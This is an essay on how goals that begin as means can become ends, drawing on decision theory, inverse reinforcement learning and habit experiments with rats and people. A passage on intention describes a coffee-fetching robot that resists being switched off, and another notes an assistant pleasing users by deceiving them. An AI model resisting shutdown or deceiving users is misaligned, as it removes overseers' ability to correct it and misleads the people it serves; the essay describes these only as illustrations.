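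But no genes are terminal. The chlorophyll genes evolved early, and later genes evolved to work with them. Other genes could in principle replace the chlorophyll genes, but it is very hard to do this without breaking everything that depends on them. Ngo thinks human values develop similarly. We start with some early values and find strategies for achieving them. These strategies become fixed, and we then adopt further strategies to serve them. A goal may seem terminal just because so much else depends on it. Ngo would describe a person's goals by which ones have power over which others, and how easily each could be replaced, without calling any of them terminal.

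Tomas's goal fits this description. By his third year he has chosen his friends and his flat around becoming a doctor, and his girlfriend has been patient with his rota for the sake of it. Giving up the goal would unsettle all of this. But a goal can be hard to replace even if nobody wants it for its own sake. A mortgage also shapes where people live and what jobs they take, and most of them would gladly be rid of it.

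One reply to Ngo defends the old division between means and ends. If you eat spinach only because you believe it is healthy, you may stop when you learn that it isn't, but if you eat chocolate because you like it, there is no such belief to correct. Ngo's description leaves out whether a goal depends on such a belief, which is what we most need to know about Nadia. Her goal could have been deeply entrenched and still have depended on a wrong figure about jobs.

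Another critic accepts that strategies sometimes become values, mostly in childhood, but thinks the view makes false predictions if it is meant to explain all human values. Many people work for decades at jobs they never come to love. Others love an activity the first time they try it, even though they had no particular reason to try it and have had no time to build anything on it.

The first observation shows that using a means for a long time isn't enough to make it an end. Fusion theory may explain some of the difference. An office worker's salary arrives at the end of the month and could come from many other jobs, so two of the four conditions for fusion are missing. For a nurse who sees a patient's pain ease within minutes, the work and the goal are much more closely connected. The second observation shows that some ends don't begin as means. That counts against Ngo's account as a general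 theory, but not against the more modest claim that some means become ends.

The same critic objected that every new goal is bad for the goals a person already has, since it competes with them. Ngo answered that new employees aren't purely bad for a company's existing employees. His premise is that people can't create a goal without making it terminal in some sense, just as a company can't hire people without giving them some influence over its culture. The critic replied that we can often work out what to do directly from a goal, at least in small cases, and asked why larger plans should require new goals. Yudkowsky's idealised planner supports the critic, because it stores intermediate steps without valuing them. Ngo's premise may still be true as a claim about human psychology rather than planning in general, since people need to care about an exam to get through six months of revision.

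A third reply extends the comparison with a company. Managers usually dismiss an employee who no longer helps, and people usually drop a subgoal in the same way. But some employees become hard to dismiss, and staff can even push their founders around. Suppose the founders of a small research charity could press a button that let it grow without ever coming to care about profit or beating its rivals. The critic thinks they should press it. If so, our tendency to turn means into ends isn't good just because we have it. Ngo is more optimistic. He thinks we begin as children with vague values and develop them in useful directions, and that the resulting goals can satisfy the original ones while going far beyond them. He has no formal method for deciding which goals to follow, but suggests looking for compromise goals that keep the most important parts of each.

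### Ends, habits and means that still work

From the outside, a means that has become an end can look just like a means that is still useful, or like a habit. Suppose Tomas learns Portuguese because many patients at his hospital speak it. Four years later he moves to a town where nobody speaks it, but still studies for ten minutes every morning.

Portuguese may still be a means for Tomas. He might plan to move back, or hope to impress his girlfriend's Brazilian parents, in which case the purpose he told people about was never his only one. If he has no such purpose left, he should stop once he notices this, and he shouldn't mind stopping. While the purpose lasts, he should be willing to replace his lessons with anything that serves it better, such as a good translation app.

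If it is a habit, he opens his textbook because he always does so on the 7.40 train. We would expect him to carry on even after realising that he no longer needs the language, but probably to stop when he starts cycling to work. He wouldn't go to any trouble to continue and might not notice for a week that he had stopped. Mill thought that the will begins as "the child of desire" but can come under the control of habit, so that we go on doing things we no longer want for themselves.

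If speaking Portuguese has become an end, losing the train journey won't stop him. He will study at lunch, look for a conversation group or spend his holidays in Porto, and a perfect translation app will be no substitute. He will probably miss the language if he has to give it up, as the banker misses the sea. He may also adopt new means to it, which people don't do for a mere habit.

More than one of these can be true at once, and one can lead to another. Mill remarks that we often desire a thing only because we have got used to willing it, so a few years of dull mornings on the train could leave Tomas with a real love of Portuguese. Tomas may also be slow to notice that his purpose has gone. A means would then look like a habit for a while, so what he does in the first week after moving is poor evidence. To separate the three, someone would have to make sure he knew the old purpose had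 gone, change his surroundings, and see what he went out of his way to do. Experimenters attempt roughly this when they make an outcome unwanted and check whether the behaviour stops.

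## Can behaviour show whether ends or beliefs have changed?

In a comment under *The EA movement's values are drifting. You're allowed to stay put* (2022), a reader imagines two billionaires, April and Autumn. The forum post, by Marisa, is about effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. At first, both women pay for mosquito nets through the Against Malaria Foundation rather than fund research on AI alignment, which aims to make powerful AI systems do what people want. They think successful alignment research would be as good as saving 10 billion lives, but that funding it has only a 0.01 per cent chance of working. That makes it worth 1 million lives on average, and they can save more with nets.

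Later, both switch to alignment research. April now thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of working. Autumn hasn't changed her mind about the odds, but moral arguments about future generations have persuaded her that success would be as good as saving 10 trillion lives.

| | Chance of success | Worth of success, in lives | Expected lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both, at first | 0.01% | 10 billion | 1 million |
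| April, later | 10% | 10 billion | 1 billion |
| Autumn, later | 0.01% | 10 trillion | 1 billion |

April has changed a belief and Autumn has changed a value, but they now write the same cheques. The commenter concludes that nobody could tell from their behaviour alone which of them had made which change.

Even the labels are less clear than they look, because the worth of success depends partly on beliefs. Autumn might have reached 10 trillion by learning that far more people could live in the future than she had thought, which would be a change of belief. Or she might always have wanted to help people and only now decided that this includes people who don't exist yet, which would be closer to specification.

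### Could a bet separate them?

We could try to find out what April and Autumn believe by offering them a bet. Suppose each can give up enough money to save 10 lives with nets, and in return receive enough to save 1,000 lives if the alignment research works. April accepts because she expects to save 100 lives (10 per cent of 1,000), while Autumn refuses because she expects to save only a tenth of a life.

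This works only if a life saved is worth as much to Autumn when the research succeeds as when it fails. Perhaps she thinks a child saved from malaria would live far longer and better in a world with safe AI, so she counts each life saved there as a thousand. The bet is then worth 100 to her too, and she accepts it, as April does.

The idea of reading people's beliefs from their bets goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti. In 1954, Leonard Savage made it rigorous. He proved that if someone's choices meet certain conditions, we can describe the person as maximising expected utility, and that only one set of probabilities fits that description. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, explains why this doesn't tell us what the person believes.

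Suppose the person doesn't know which of several states of the world is the real one. An option f leads to the outcome f(s) in state s. If the person gives each state a probability p(s) and each outcome a utility u, the option's score is:

Σ p(s) × u(f(s))

Now take any other set of probabilities q that doesn't rule out any state, and multiply the utilities in each state by p(s)/q(s):

Σ q(s) × [p(s)/q(s)] × u(f(s)) = Σ p(s) × u(f(s))

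The q's cancel, so every option keeps its score. Someone with beliefs q and the adjusted utilities would therefore make the same choices as someone with beliefs p and utilities u, however many such options we offered them.

For example, suppose Tomas doesn't care whether he is promised £100 if he falls ill next year or £100 if he stays well. He may think he is as likely to fall ill as not, and expect money to be equally useful either way. Or he may put the chance of illness at one in three and expect money to be twice as useful if he is ill and can't work. He would be indifferent in the second case too, because 1/3 × 2 equals 2/3 × 1.

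Savage's proof singles out one set of probabilities only if we assume that an outcome has the same utility in every state. Baccelli points out that choices can't confirm this assumption, because someone whose utilities vary by state, with probabilities adjusted to compensate, can make the same choices and so meet all of Savage's conditions too. In an example Baccelli takes from earlier work, an event determines the exchange rate between two currencies. If these are dollars and euros, a euro might be worth one dollar if the event happens and two if it doesn't. Someone who is indifferent between winning a dollar if the event happens and winning a dollar if it doesn't seems to give the event a probability of one half. If we offer the same person bets in euros and assume that a euro always has the same utility for them, the probability seems to be one third.

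Ramsey's solution was to start from an event that the person doesn't care about in itself. Baccelli objects that this assumes the problem away, since we would have to already know that the person doesn't care about the event. Karni and Schmeidler, in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, keep Savage's framework but let utility depend on events. The probabilities are then no longer unique, and Karni and Schmeidler give separate economic reasons for choosing one set.

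The assumption is harmless for many bets, such as those on a coin toss, because hardly anyone needs money more when the coin lands heads. It is least safe for the kind of decision that matters here. A secure job may be worth much more to Nadia in a recession, when her friends are out of work, so her choices between jobs could reflect either how likely she thinks a recession is or how much she would mind one.

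Professional traders make use of this ambiguity. According to *Utility functions and probabilities are entangled*, which gives a longer version of the April and Autumn example, they often price financial products as if losses were more likely than they are, because this is easier than modelling how much people dislike losing money.

### Valuing the steps or only the result

Behaviour can also leave it unclear which of a person's goals are ends. Suppose that, in their first year, Nadia cares only about treating patients, while Tomas also cares about each step on the way. We can give every event a number for how much each of them values it.

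| What happens | Nadia | Tomas |
|---|---|---|
| Gets into medical school | 0 | 4 |
| Qualifies | 0 | 3 |
| Treats patients | 10 | 3 |
| Total for the whole path | 10 | 10 |
| Gets in, then leaves | 0 | 4 − 4 = 0 |

Tomas is delighted to get in, but he would be just as upset to leave. His total is the same as Nadia's whether or not he finishes, so they will make the same decisions if they face the same costs and odds.

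This is an example of *reward shaping*, a method from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn by trial and error to earn as much reward as possible. A programmer who wants to encourage a program along the way can replace its original reward r with:

r' = r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

Here s is the situation before a step and s' the situation after it. Φ gives each situation a number, which the programmer can choose freely. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. For Tomas, γ is 1, and Φ is 0 for an applicant, 4 for a student, 7 for a qualified doctor and 0 once the story is over. Qualifying is therefore worth 7 − 4 = 3 to him, and treating patients is worth 10 + 0 − 7 = 3.

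Along any path, Tomas gains the number for each situation when he arrives and loses it when he moves on. These gains and losses cancel, leaving only the number for the situation he started in, which his later choices can't affect. The result holds for any Φ, so he could dread every exam and feel relieved afterwards and still act like Nadia.

Valuing a means for itself can still affect behaviour. If Tomas would always be glad to have got into medical school, even after leaving, he would keep his 4 points and might enrol knowing that he would drop out, which Nadia would never do. The behaviour of Mill's miser also shows that he values money for itself, because he won't spend his coins on the things that first made him want them. Under reward shaping, an attachment stays hidden only if it makes leaving a step exactly as bad as reaching it was good.

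Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, discuss this as part of a wider *identification problem*. They survey two fields, one in economics and one in computer science, that try to infer what people want from long sequences of choices. They conclude that, without further assumptions, even complete data on behaviour would fit more than one combination of wants, beliefs and discounting, because there are more unknowns than facts to determine them. In a world with three situations and two possible actions in each, three numbers fully describe someone's behaviour, namely the probability that they choose the first action in each situation. Explaining that behaviour requires six rewards, a dozen probabilities for where the actions lead, and a discount factor.

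We can always explain a person's behaviour perfectly by assuming that they find each action rewarding to the extent that they tend to choose it. Rawat and Rust give a formula for this, in which the reward for an action equals the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. On this account, Nadia studied anatomy because she wanted to study anatomy, and left because she wanted to leave. This explanation fits everything she has done but doesn't help us predict what she would do if her circumstances changed.

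Economists often deal with this problem by assuming a value for one action in each situation. In a study of people who read serialised fiction, for example, researchers set the value of giving up on a story at zero. Rawat and Rust warn that this is "far from innocuous". If the assumption is wrong, the model can fit the data perfectly while misrepresenting what people want, and it may mispredict what they will do under new conditions.

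### People who make mistakes

The cases so far involve people who do what they think is best. Real people don't always do this, which adds another possible explanation for a change in behaviour.

Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of a person deciding whether to join a gym. Buying a membership is worth −1, exercising −16, enjoying the results 30 and going home 0. The person discounts *hyperbolically*, as many experiments suggest people do, so something t steps away counts for 1/(1 + t) of its full value. Before joining, they score the whole plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which is better than going home, so they buy the membership. At the gym door, exercise is immediate and the results are one step away, so the rest of the plan scores −16 + 30/2 = −1 and they go home.

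This person still assigns the same values, −16 and 30, and has the same beliefs about what exercise does. The only difference is that the unpleasant part is now closer. An observer might nevertheless say that the person had stopped caring about fitness or had lost faith in exercise. Similarly, a student who signs up for six years of training and leaves just before the hardest year may not have changed their values or beliefs. Skalse and Abate prove that, even with unlimited data on people who discount like this, we generally can't learn enough about what they want to work out what would be best for them.

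They at least assume that we know how the person discounts. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what we could learn if we didn't know how rational someone was. They divide a person into a *reward function*, which contains everything the person wants, and a *planner*, which turns those wants into actions and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. They prove that even if we knew exactly what Nadia would do in every situation, she could still want anything, because for any set of wants, some planner would turn them into her behaviour.

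For example, she may want nothing and have a planner that makes her do these things anyway. Or she may hate everything she does and have a planner that always picks the worst option.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't exclude these absurd explanations by preferring simpler ones. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could produce it. Every explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce Nadia's behaviour, and the absurd ones contain hardly anything else, so they are about as short as an explanation can be. A sensible account, with human wants and weaknesses, would be longer. Even if we found it, we could reverse both the wants and the planner to get another account of about the same length, in which she wants the opposite. This part of the argument isn't a full proof, because it depends on using a "reasonable" programming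 language, and nobody has managed to define what counts as reasonable.

Nobody will conclude that Nadia secretly hates public health, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we reject the idea because of assumptions we already hold about people, not because of anything we have seen her do. They call these *normative assumptions*, and think that people must share many of them, since we often agree about when someone is being irrational.

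The problem is more troubling when the competing explanations are less absurd. Suppose Nadia leaves medicine because she is exhausted. If we treat exhaustion as part of her planner, she still wants to be a doctor and is making a mistake. If we treat it as part of what she wants, she has come to value rest more and is acting sensibly. Watching her for longer wouldn't settle which is right, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume we know everything she would do.

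### What can break the tie

People do tell such cases apart in ordinary life, often correctly, by relying on something besides the original choice.

New evidence might show whether ends or beliefs have changed. If a convincing report gave alignment research a 0.01 per cent chance of working, April would go back to buying nets. Autumn would carry on, because she already believed the chance was that low.

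A reader's discussion of *Utility functions and probabilities are entangled* gives another example. A founder has a 10 per cent chance of making $9 billion but finds it more comforting to think of this as a 90 per cent chance of making $1 billion. The expected profit is $900 million either way. The founder then gets good news that is twice as likely if the company is going to succeed as if it isn't. This should raise the 10 per cent chance to about 18 per cent and the 90 per cent chance to about 95 per cent. The two descriptions no longer agree, because the correct expected profit is now about $1.64 billion, and matching it would take a 164 per cent chance of making $1 billion.

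This exposes the founder only because, in the comforting story, the founder has changed what success is worth but not what anything else is worth. Baccelli's formula requires adjusting every outcome, so a salary from an ordinary job would have to count for a ninth as much if the company would have succeeded and nine times as much if it would have failed. With those adjustments, the founder would choose correctly between the company and the job both before and after the good news. Evidence therefore distinguishes April from Autumn if we make the reasonable assumption that saving a child with a net is worth the same to each of them however the research turns out.

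We can also watch what people do when the odds change. Suppose nine in ten students usually pass an exam. Nadia wants to pass it, while Tomas has come to value sitting it, and how much he values it reflects that pass rate. They behave alike until the rate falls to one in ten. Nadia may then decide that the exam isn't worth the trouble, but Tomas still values sitting it as much as before. Rawat and Rust make the general point that different rewards can lead to the same behaviour under one set of odds and different behaviour under another.

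They describe an experiment with a simulated four-legged ant that shows how much this can matter. One program learned to walk by imitation, and the reward it learned depended on how the ant's body had worked during training. When the researchers disabled two legs, this program failed completely. Another program, which had learned a reward that didn't depend on these details, found a new way to crawl.

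But a change in the odds won't reveal every attachment. In the earlier table, Tomas valued *reaching* each step and lost that value on leaving it. The gain and loss cancel along every path he could take, however likely each path is, so he would respond to the new pass rate exactly as Nadia does.

A related approach is to observe several people who want the same thing in different circumstances. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out when this is enough to identify their rewards. With one person, we can assign any values to the situations and still find rewards that fit the behaviour. With a second person, the same rewards must fit both people's behaviour, which rules out most of the possibilities. If their circumstances differ enough, only one set of rewards remains, apart from a constant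 that we could add to all of them without affecting anyone's choices. In some cases, the two people need only differ in how heavily they discount the future.

Rolland and colleagues show that no number of people is enough when the world includes something nobody can influence, such as the weather. Nadia may love sunny days for their own sake, but nothing she does can bring one about, so we can't tell from her choices how much she values them. This may not matter for some purposes, since what we do learn can still be enough to predict how people would act somewhere new.

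The bigger difficulty is the condition that everyone wants the same thing. We can't assume that Nadia and Tomas do, since that is what they are arguing about. Observing Nadia twice instead, once at sixteen and once in her third year, raises the same problem, because to combine the two observations we would have to assume that her ends had stayed the same, which is what we are trying to find out. We would need several choices from each period to work out her ends at each time separately.

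Baccelli discusses another kind of evidence, from people who can influence which state of the world occurs. They will shift the probabilities depending on what they stand to gain, so one fixed adjustment of the utilities usually can't compensate for every change in the probabilities. If they have enough ways of influencing events, only one set of beliefs fits their choices. Baccelli shows that certain kinds of caution can also identify beliefs, for instance when people judge each option by the least favourable of several estimates, though some economists had thought that only influence over events could. Both results assume that a person's utilities don't vary with the option they choose. If someone simply maximises expected utility and can't affect events, their choices still can't identify their beliefs.

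### When we know what someone believes

We can most easily tell whether ends or beliefs explain a change in behaviour when we know one of the two independently. Rawat and Rust describe how researchers inferred professional tennis players' beliefs about where to serve, which was possible because we can safely assume that the server wants to win the game.

It is usually easier to find out what people believe about careers than what they want from them. Economists often assume *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities, which researchers can estimate from data. This assumption can be badly misleading about Nadia, who at first put her chance of security in public health at 0.4 instead of 0.7. If an economist assumed that she knew the true figure, her staying in medicine would suggest that she gave relief of suffering a weight of no more than 4 out of 10.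 At that weight, with the other 6 on security, the two careers tie on the true figures at 7.4 points each. When she read the news about jobs and left medicine, the economist would think she had come to care more about suffering, although both weights had been 5 all along.

So we need to know what Nadia herself believed. Suppose the news never reached her, so she still has her old estimates for both careers. But two years on the wards have changed her weights for relief and security from 5 each to 7 for relief and 3 for security. Medicine now scores 7 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.9 = 6.2, and public health scores 7 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.4 = 6.8. She applies to transfer, just as she did when only her belief about jobs had changed.

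To find out which happened, we could offer her two other jobs whose prospects she and everyone else agree on. One is a short contract with an outbreak response team. It would give her a 0.9 chance of relieving as much suffering as she hopes to and a 0.2 chance of security. The other is a permanent post in a quiet health office, where those chances would be 0.4 and 0.8.

| Nadia's weights (relief, security) | Outbreak team | Health office |
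|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 5.5 | 6.0 |
| 7 and 3 | 6.9 | 5.2 |

She will choose the health office if only her belief about jobs has changed, but join the outbreak team if her weights have changed to 7 and 3. Her old beliefs about public health no longer affect the choice.

The test distinguishes these two stories, but it can mislead us if neither is true. Suppose Nadia's weights had always been 6 and 4. On her old beliefs, she would have stayed in medicine (6.6 against 6.4), and the news about jobs would have made her leave (7.6 against 6.6). She would also have chosen the outbreak team (6.2 against 5.6), and we would wrongly conclude that her values had changed. We can infer roughly what her weights are now from her choice, but to detect a change we also need to know what they were before.

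It would be better to offer her the original choice again, asking whether she would still leave medicine if public health jobs were as insecure as she used to think. She would stay if her weights were 6 and 4, but leave if they were 7 and 3. If she once chose medicine at those odds and now rejects it at the same odds, the news about jobs can't be the reason. We could then suspect that her weights had changed, or perhaps that she had become more willing to take risks.

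Even this question can miss a change in what Nadia counts as relief, because people who agree that a job has a 0.9 chance of relieving suffering have already agreed on what relief means. If she has only widened her idea of relief to include keeping people from falling ill, the calculation will give public health a higher chance of relieving suffering, and we will probably mistake this for a change of belief.

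### Deciding what counts as a change of values

Even if we knew everything about Nadia's state of mind at sixteen and in her third year, we would still have to say which differences were changes in her values.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) faced this question in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, which models AI assistants whose users change over time. Someone who has just eaten breakfast no longer wants breakfast, and it would be odd to say that their values had changed. Carroll and colleagues think the same is usually true of someone who has only learned a new fact. But methods that learn what people want from their feedback pick up hunger, moods and false beliefs along with everything else. The model therefore combines all of these into a single "cognitive state" and leaves open which changes in it count as changes of preference.

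They agree that it would be useful to model beliefs separately, but argue that doing so requires "normative stances", or judgements about what ought to count. For instance, an assistant that only tried to please its user could do so by deceiving them. To prevent this, a designer might make it aim for what the user would want if their beliefs were correct. The designer would then have judged that the user's informed wishes should count for more than their actual ones.

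Two of their examples show why we can't make this decision from the structure of a case alone. Bob doesn't want an AI system to show him conspiracy theories, even if he were to start believing them. If the system shows him some anyway, he becomes a believer and wants to see them all the time. Diana is slumped on the couch with her phone and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercising. If it nudges her anyway, she feels full of energy and wants it to nudge her whenever she is tired. The two cases are mathematically identical, with the same options, transitions and scores. Yet many people would side with Bob as he was before the change and with Diana as she was after it.

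Carroll and colleagues accept that a more detailed model would help, but doubt that anyone could include everything relevant. The objection that adding the difference between exercise and conspiracy theories would solve the problem also concedes much of their point, because we have to judge which details are relevant. A stronger objection is that whether someone's values have changed is a different question from whether the change was good. Bob and Diana both clearly change, and the examples concern which version of each we should listen to.

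The two questions are hard to keep apart in practice, though, because we often decide whether someone's values have changed by asking whether their later wishes deserve to be taken seriously. We don't always do this. If April found out that her 10 per cent was a misprint and went back to buying nets the same afternoon, hardly anyone would say that her values had changed twice. But Nadia's parents might see two years of broken sleep as something like hunger, which affects what she wants today and will pass, while Nadia might see those years as the time when she learned what mattered to her. They could agree about every choice she has made or would make and still disagree about whether her values had changed.

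## What happens to a goal when its purpose is removed?

Before asking whether Nadia's values have changed, she and her parents could ask whether she wanted to be a doctor only to help the sick. If so, she should stop wanting it once she sees that it no longer serves that purpose. The view that people derive their goals from basic values therefore suggests testing a goal by removing its purpose and seeing whether the person still wants it.

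It is hard to know what a goal's purpose was and whether that purpose has really gone. Experimenters have tried removing a goal's purpose, first in rats and then in people, and much of their disagreement is about these two questions.

### Guaranteeing the outcome another way

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) makes the test more precise by defining intention. Someone who takes an action *intends* to cause an outcome if another action would become just as good for them if it were also guaranteed to cause that outcome. For example, Alice waters her plants. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them, so she waters them intending to make them grow.

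This definition separates what people aim at from side effects they merely foresee. Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. If the insurer were going to pay him anyway, he would no longer want to start the fire, so he intends to get the money. If something else were going to destroy the car, he would still want to start the fire, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car.

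People often act for several reasons at once. Alice gives to charity because she wants to help people, look good to her friends and pay less tax, and none of these reasons alone would make her give. Ward and colleagues therefore look for a smallest set of outcomes that, if someone guaranteed them all, would make keeping the money just as good as giving it. Alice also receives the charity's newsletter, but it isn't in the set because it makes no difference to her choice. Nadia's three reasons for choosing medicine would need to be considered together in the same way.

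### Breaking the link

The definition covers means as well as ends. In another example, a robot has to fetch coffee, which requires it to get beans, operate an espresso machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off before it has finished. If the beans were going to arrive anyway, the robot could skip getting them and be just as well off, so it intends to get the beans. By the same reasoning, it intends to fetch the coffee.

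To tell these apart, we also need to break the link between the beans and the coffee. Suppose the robot can still get beans but knows the espresso machine is beyond repair. If it wanted the beans only for coffee, it no longer has a reason to get them. If it keeps filling the cupboard with beans, it may want them for their own sake or for some other purpose.

Nadia could try this by imagining a medical licence, earned in the usual way, that would never let her treat anyone. If she would still want it, she wants either the licence itself or something else that comes with it, such as her father's approval. She could then imagine that her father didn't care either, and keep removing purposes until none were left. If she still wanted the licence then, it would be an end in itself for her.

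Both steps depend on what a person believes. Ward and colleagues discuss a man called Louis who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead, but he didn't intend to kill him by running over the pedestrian, because he didn't know who the pedestrian was. For the same reason, breaking a link won't affect what someone intends until they notice the break.

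Ward and colleagues show that an agent's intentions can be inferred from its behaviour if we assume that it always adapts in the best way to changes in its situation. But a robot that fetched beans out of habit wouldn't adapt, so an observer might wrongly think it had come to love beans.

### Desires that vanish without having been means

Suppose that the goal does disappear when its purpose goes. It is tempting to conclude that the goal was a means, but *Structures of Dynamic Desire* (2009), a blog post about the philosopher Peter Railton's theory of desire, describes other possibilities. Its main example is someone who wants to try an exotic fruit and expects it to taste new and pleasant. This desire could have any of several structures:

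| Kind of desire | Would another source of the same taste do? | What happens if the fruit is bland |
|---|---|---|
| *Instrumental*: wants the taste, and the fruit only as a way to get it | Yes | The person hasn't got what they wanted |
| *Conjunctive*: wants to eat this fruit and for it to taste good | No | The person hasn't got what they wanted |
| *Conditional*: wants this fruit for itself, provided that it tastes good | No | The desire lapses, so nothing has frustrated it |
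| *Contingent*: wants this fruit for itself, but only because they happen to expect a good taste | No | The person got what they wanted, but may stop wanting such fruit |

In all four cases, someone who learned in advance that the fruit was bland would probably leave it alone. The fruit is merely a means only in the case of the instrumental desire, but an observer who saw the person lose interest after a change of belief might conclude that it was merely a means in all four.

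Nadia may similarly have wanted medicine for itself, but only as long as no other career open to her did much more good. Her epidemiology course would then have ended the desire even though medicine had never been just a means. Before the course, we could have tested this by offering her a different job that did exactly as much good. She would have been indifferent if medicine was only a means to doing good, but would have turned the job down if she wanted medicine for itself on that condition.

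Whether Nadia's desire was conditional or contingent also affects how she should see the years she spent on it. Suppose someone eats a peach because they expect it to be the last for months, and a few days later learns that there are plenty. The post argues that this person still got what they wanted, the peach, even if they would have wanted it less had they known. If Nadia's desire for medicine was contingent in this way, her two years on the wards gave her something she wanted, and learning about prevention doesn't make them a failure.

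A desire can also come from an experience that the person wouldn't give as a reason for it. In another of the post's examples, someone gets such painful brain-freeze from ice cream that they come to dislike ice cream itself, and they still dislike it after learning how to avoid the pain. Two years of night shifts could have put Nadia off medicine in the same way, in which case a better rota wouldn't necessarily bring her back.

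### Rats that kept pressing the lever

Experimenters usually look for behaviour that continues after its purpose has gone. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes the standard test, which Adams and Dickinson developed with rats.

Researchers train hungry rats to press a lever for food pellets. They then *devalue* the pellets, either by letting the rats eat until they are full or by giving them a drug that makes them feel sick after eating. Finally, they return the rats to the lever but deliver no food, so that the rats can't learn anything new from pressing. A rat that presses in order to get pellets should now press less, because it remembers what the lever produces and no longer wants it.

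When pressing a lever no longer serves its purpose, rats with moderate training press less, but rats with extensive training keep pressing. Researchers call this persistence a habit, meaning that the familiar surroundings now trigger the response regardless of what it produces.

Even in rats, the result is less dependable than this summary suggests. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* (Eder and Dignath, 2019) points out that in many studies actions did not become habits even after long training. In one classic experiment, rats learned two actions, each of which produced a different food. When the researchers paired one food with a toxin, the rats worked less for that food in particular. They didn't stop completely, which some people took as a sign of habit, but the rats may have been checking whether the action still produced nothing, or they may not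 have been put off the food entirely.

### Five attempts to create a habit in people

Tricomi and colleagues (2009) were the first to report the same effect of training in people. Their 31 participants lay in a brain scanner and pressed keys to earn two snacks, each paired with a different abstract picture. Some trained for one day and others for three. The researchers then asked them to eat one snack until they no longer found it pleasant, and showed them the pictures again without rewards. The one-day group pressed less for the snack they had tired of, but the three-day group kept pressing for it.

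De Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce habits through longer training:

| People | What they pressed for | How the researchers devalued it | Training compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | To avoid electric shocks | Disconnected the electrode on one wrist | 2 or 33 trials per signal |
| 72 | To avoid loud noises | Removed one earpiece | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal |
| 43 | Coins in a game | Announced that some coins now lost points | 32 or 160 trials per signal |
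| 64 | M&Ms and Fritos | Let people eat one until they wanted no more | 1 or 3 days |
| 51 | M&Ms and popcorn | Let people eat one until they wanted no more | 1 or 3 days |

In all five experiments, people responded less for whatever had lost its value, and longer training made no reliable difference. In the first, they cut their responses by 74 per cent for the disconnected shock but by only 2 per cent for the one still connected. In the second, people with 48 trials of training adapted less than those with 4, but people with 96 trials did not, so the habit didn't steadily strengthen with repetition.

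The last two experiments closely copied Tricomi's. In the first, in New York, the three-day group pressed the keys an average of 8,642 times during training, compared with 1,897 for the one-day group. Yet both groups responded less for the food they had eaten their fill of.

In the original study, Tricomi's participants heard only on the first day that they needn't keep pressing if they didn't want any more of a snack, while De Wit and colleagues reminded people every day. Tricomi's one-day group therefore took the test on the day they heard this, but her three-day group took it two days later, and some of them may have kept pressing because they had forgotten they were free to stop. De Wit and colleagues suspect that this difference is minor, and they also mention the noise and stress of the scanner as a possible explanation.

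### Can one day of training create a habit?

Pool and colleagues then repeated the experiment in several laboratories. In *Characterizing habit learning in the human brain*, a team led by Rani Gera repeated it while scanning 123 people, in case being in a scanner had mattered. Neither team found that longer training made people less likely to adapt.

However, both teams also sorted their participants by how much their pressing changed after they ate their fill. Most people in both training groups hardly changed, and a minority who adapted accounted for the overall result. The researchers concluded that the task produced habits so effectively that a single day was enough, which left little room for two more days to have an effect.

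This would explain why training length made no difference, but it is a surprising claim. If repetition builds habits, three days of training should build stronger habits than one. People who formed rigid habits after so little practice would also often keep doing things that had stopped working.

Gera, Barak and Schonberg (2023) suspected that the laboratory was part of the problem, since people form everyday habits over weeks, in familiar places and without an experimenter telling them to practise. In *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, they therefore gave 133 people a game to play on their own phones whenever they liked. Players landed a spaceship on a planet and dug for gold, which was worth real money. Each visit cost one unit of gold, and about one in three visits produced fifteen.

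The gold went into a warehouse. On the third day for the group with short training, and the tenth for the two groups with longer training, players learned that the warehouse was full, so for the rest of that day they would pay for each visit and gain nothing. According to the researchers' statistical model, visits fell by about 88 per cent from the day before in the short-training group, but by only 77 and 72 per cent in the other two. Earlier studies had looked for this pattern and not found it.

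This result is also fragile. When the researchers scored each player separately, from 0 for no change to 1 for stopping completely, the short and long groups had nearly the same averages (0.47 and 0.45). The share of players who stopped completely was no higher after short training. The people who used the app most also adapted best, despite having practised most.

Some players may also have had reasons other than habit to carry on. The rules required at least five visits a day, and the researchers suspect some players in the short group paid for extra visits to make sure they stayed in the experiment. To check whether players understood that gold had lost its value, the researchers also gave them five seconds in a cave where they could pay to collect more. Some collected it because they thought the cave was unrelated to the warehouse, and a few did so because it was fun.

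### Turning gold into a loss

In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) argue that many people in the snack experiments kept pressing because they still wanted the snack. Participants knew they didn't have to eat what they earned during the test, and they could save it for later. Some may have pressed because they thought earning more would count as doing well, or because they were bored. Others may have stopped eating before they were full because they felt watched or wanted to go home. All of them would seem to be pressing out of habit, although they had a reason to press.

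The researchers therefore replaced the snacks with money. At the University of Málaga, 123 students learned to press one key for pictures of diamonds and another for pictures of gold bars. Each picture added the same amount to a payment of up to €15. A reward became available only about every ten seconds, so a correct press didn't always earn one. The researchers randomly assigned the students to train for one day (two blocks of trials) or three days (twelve blocks).

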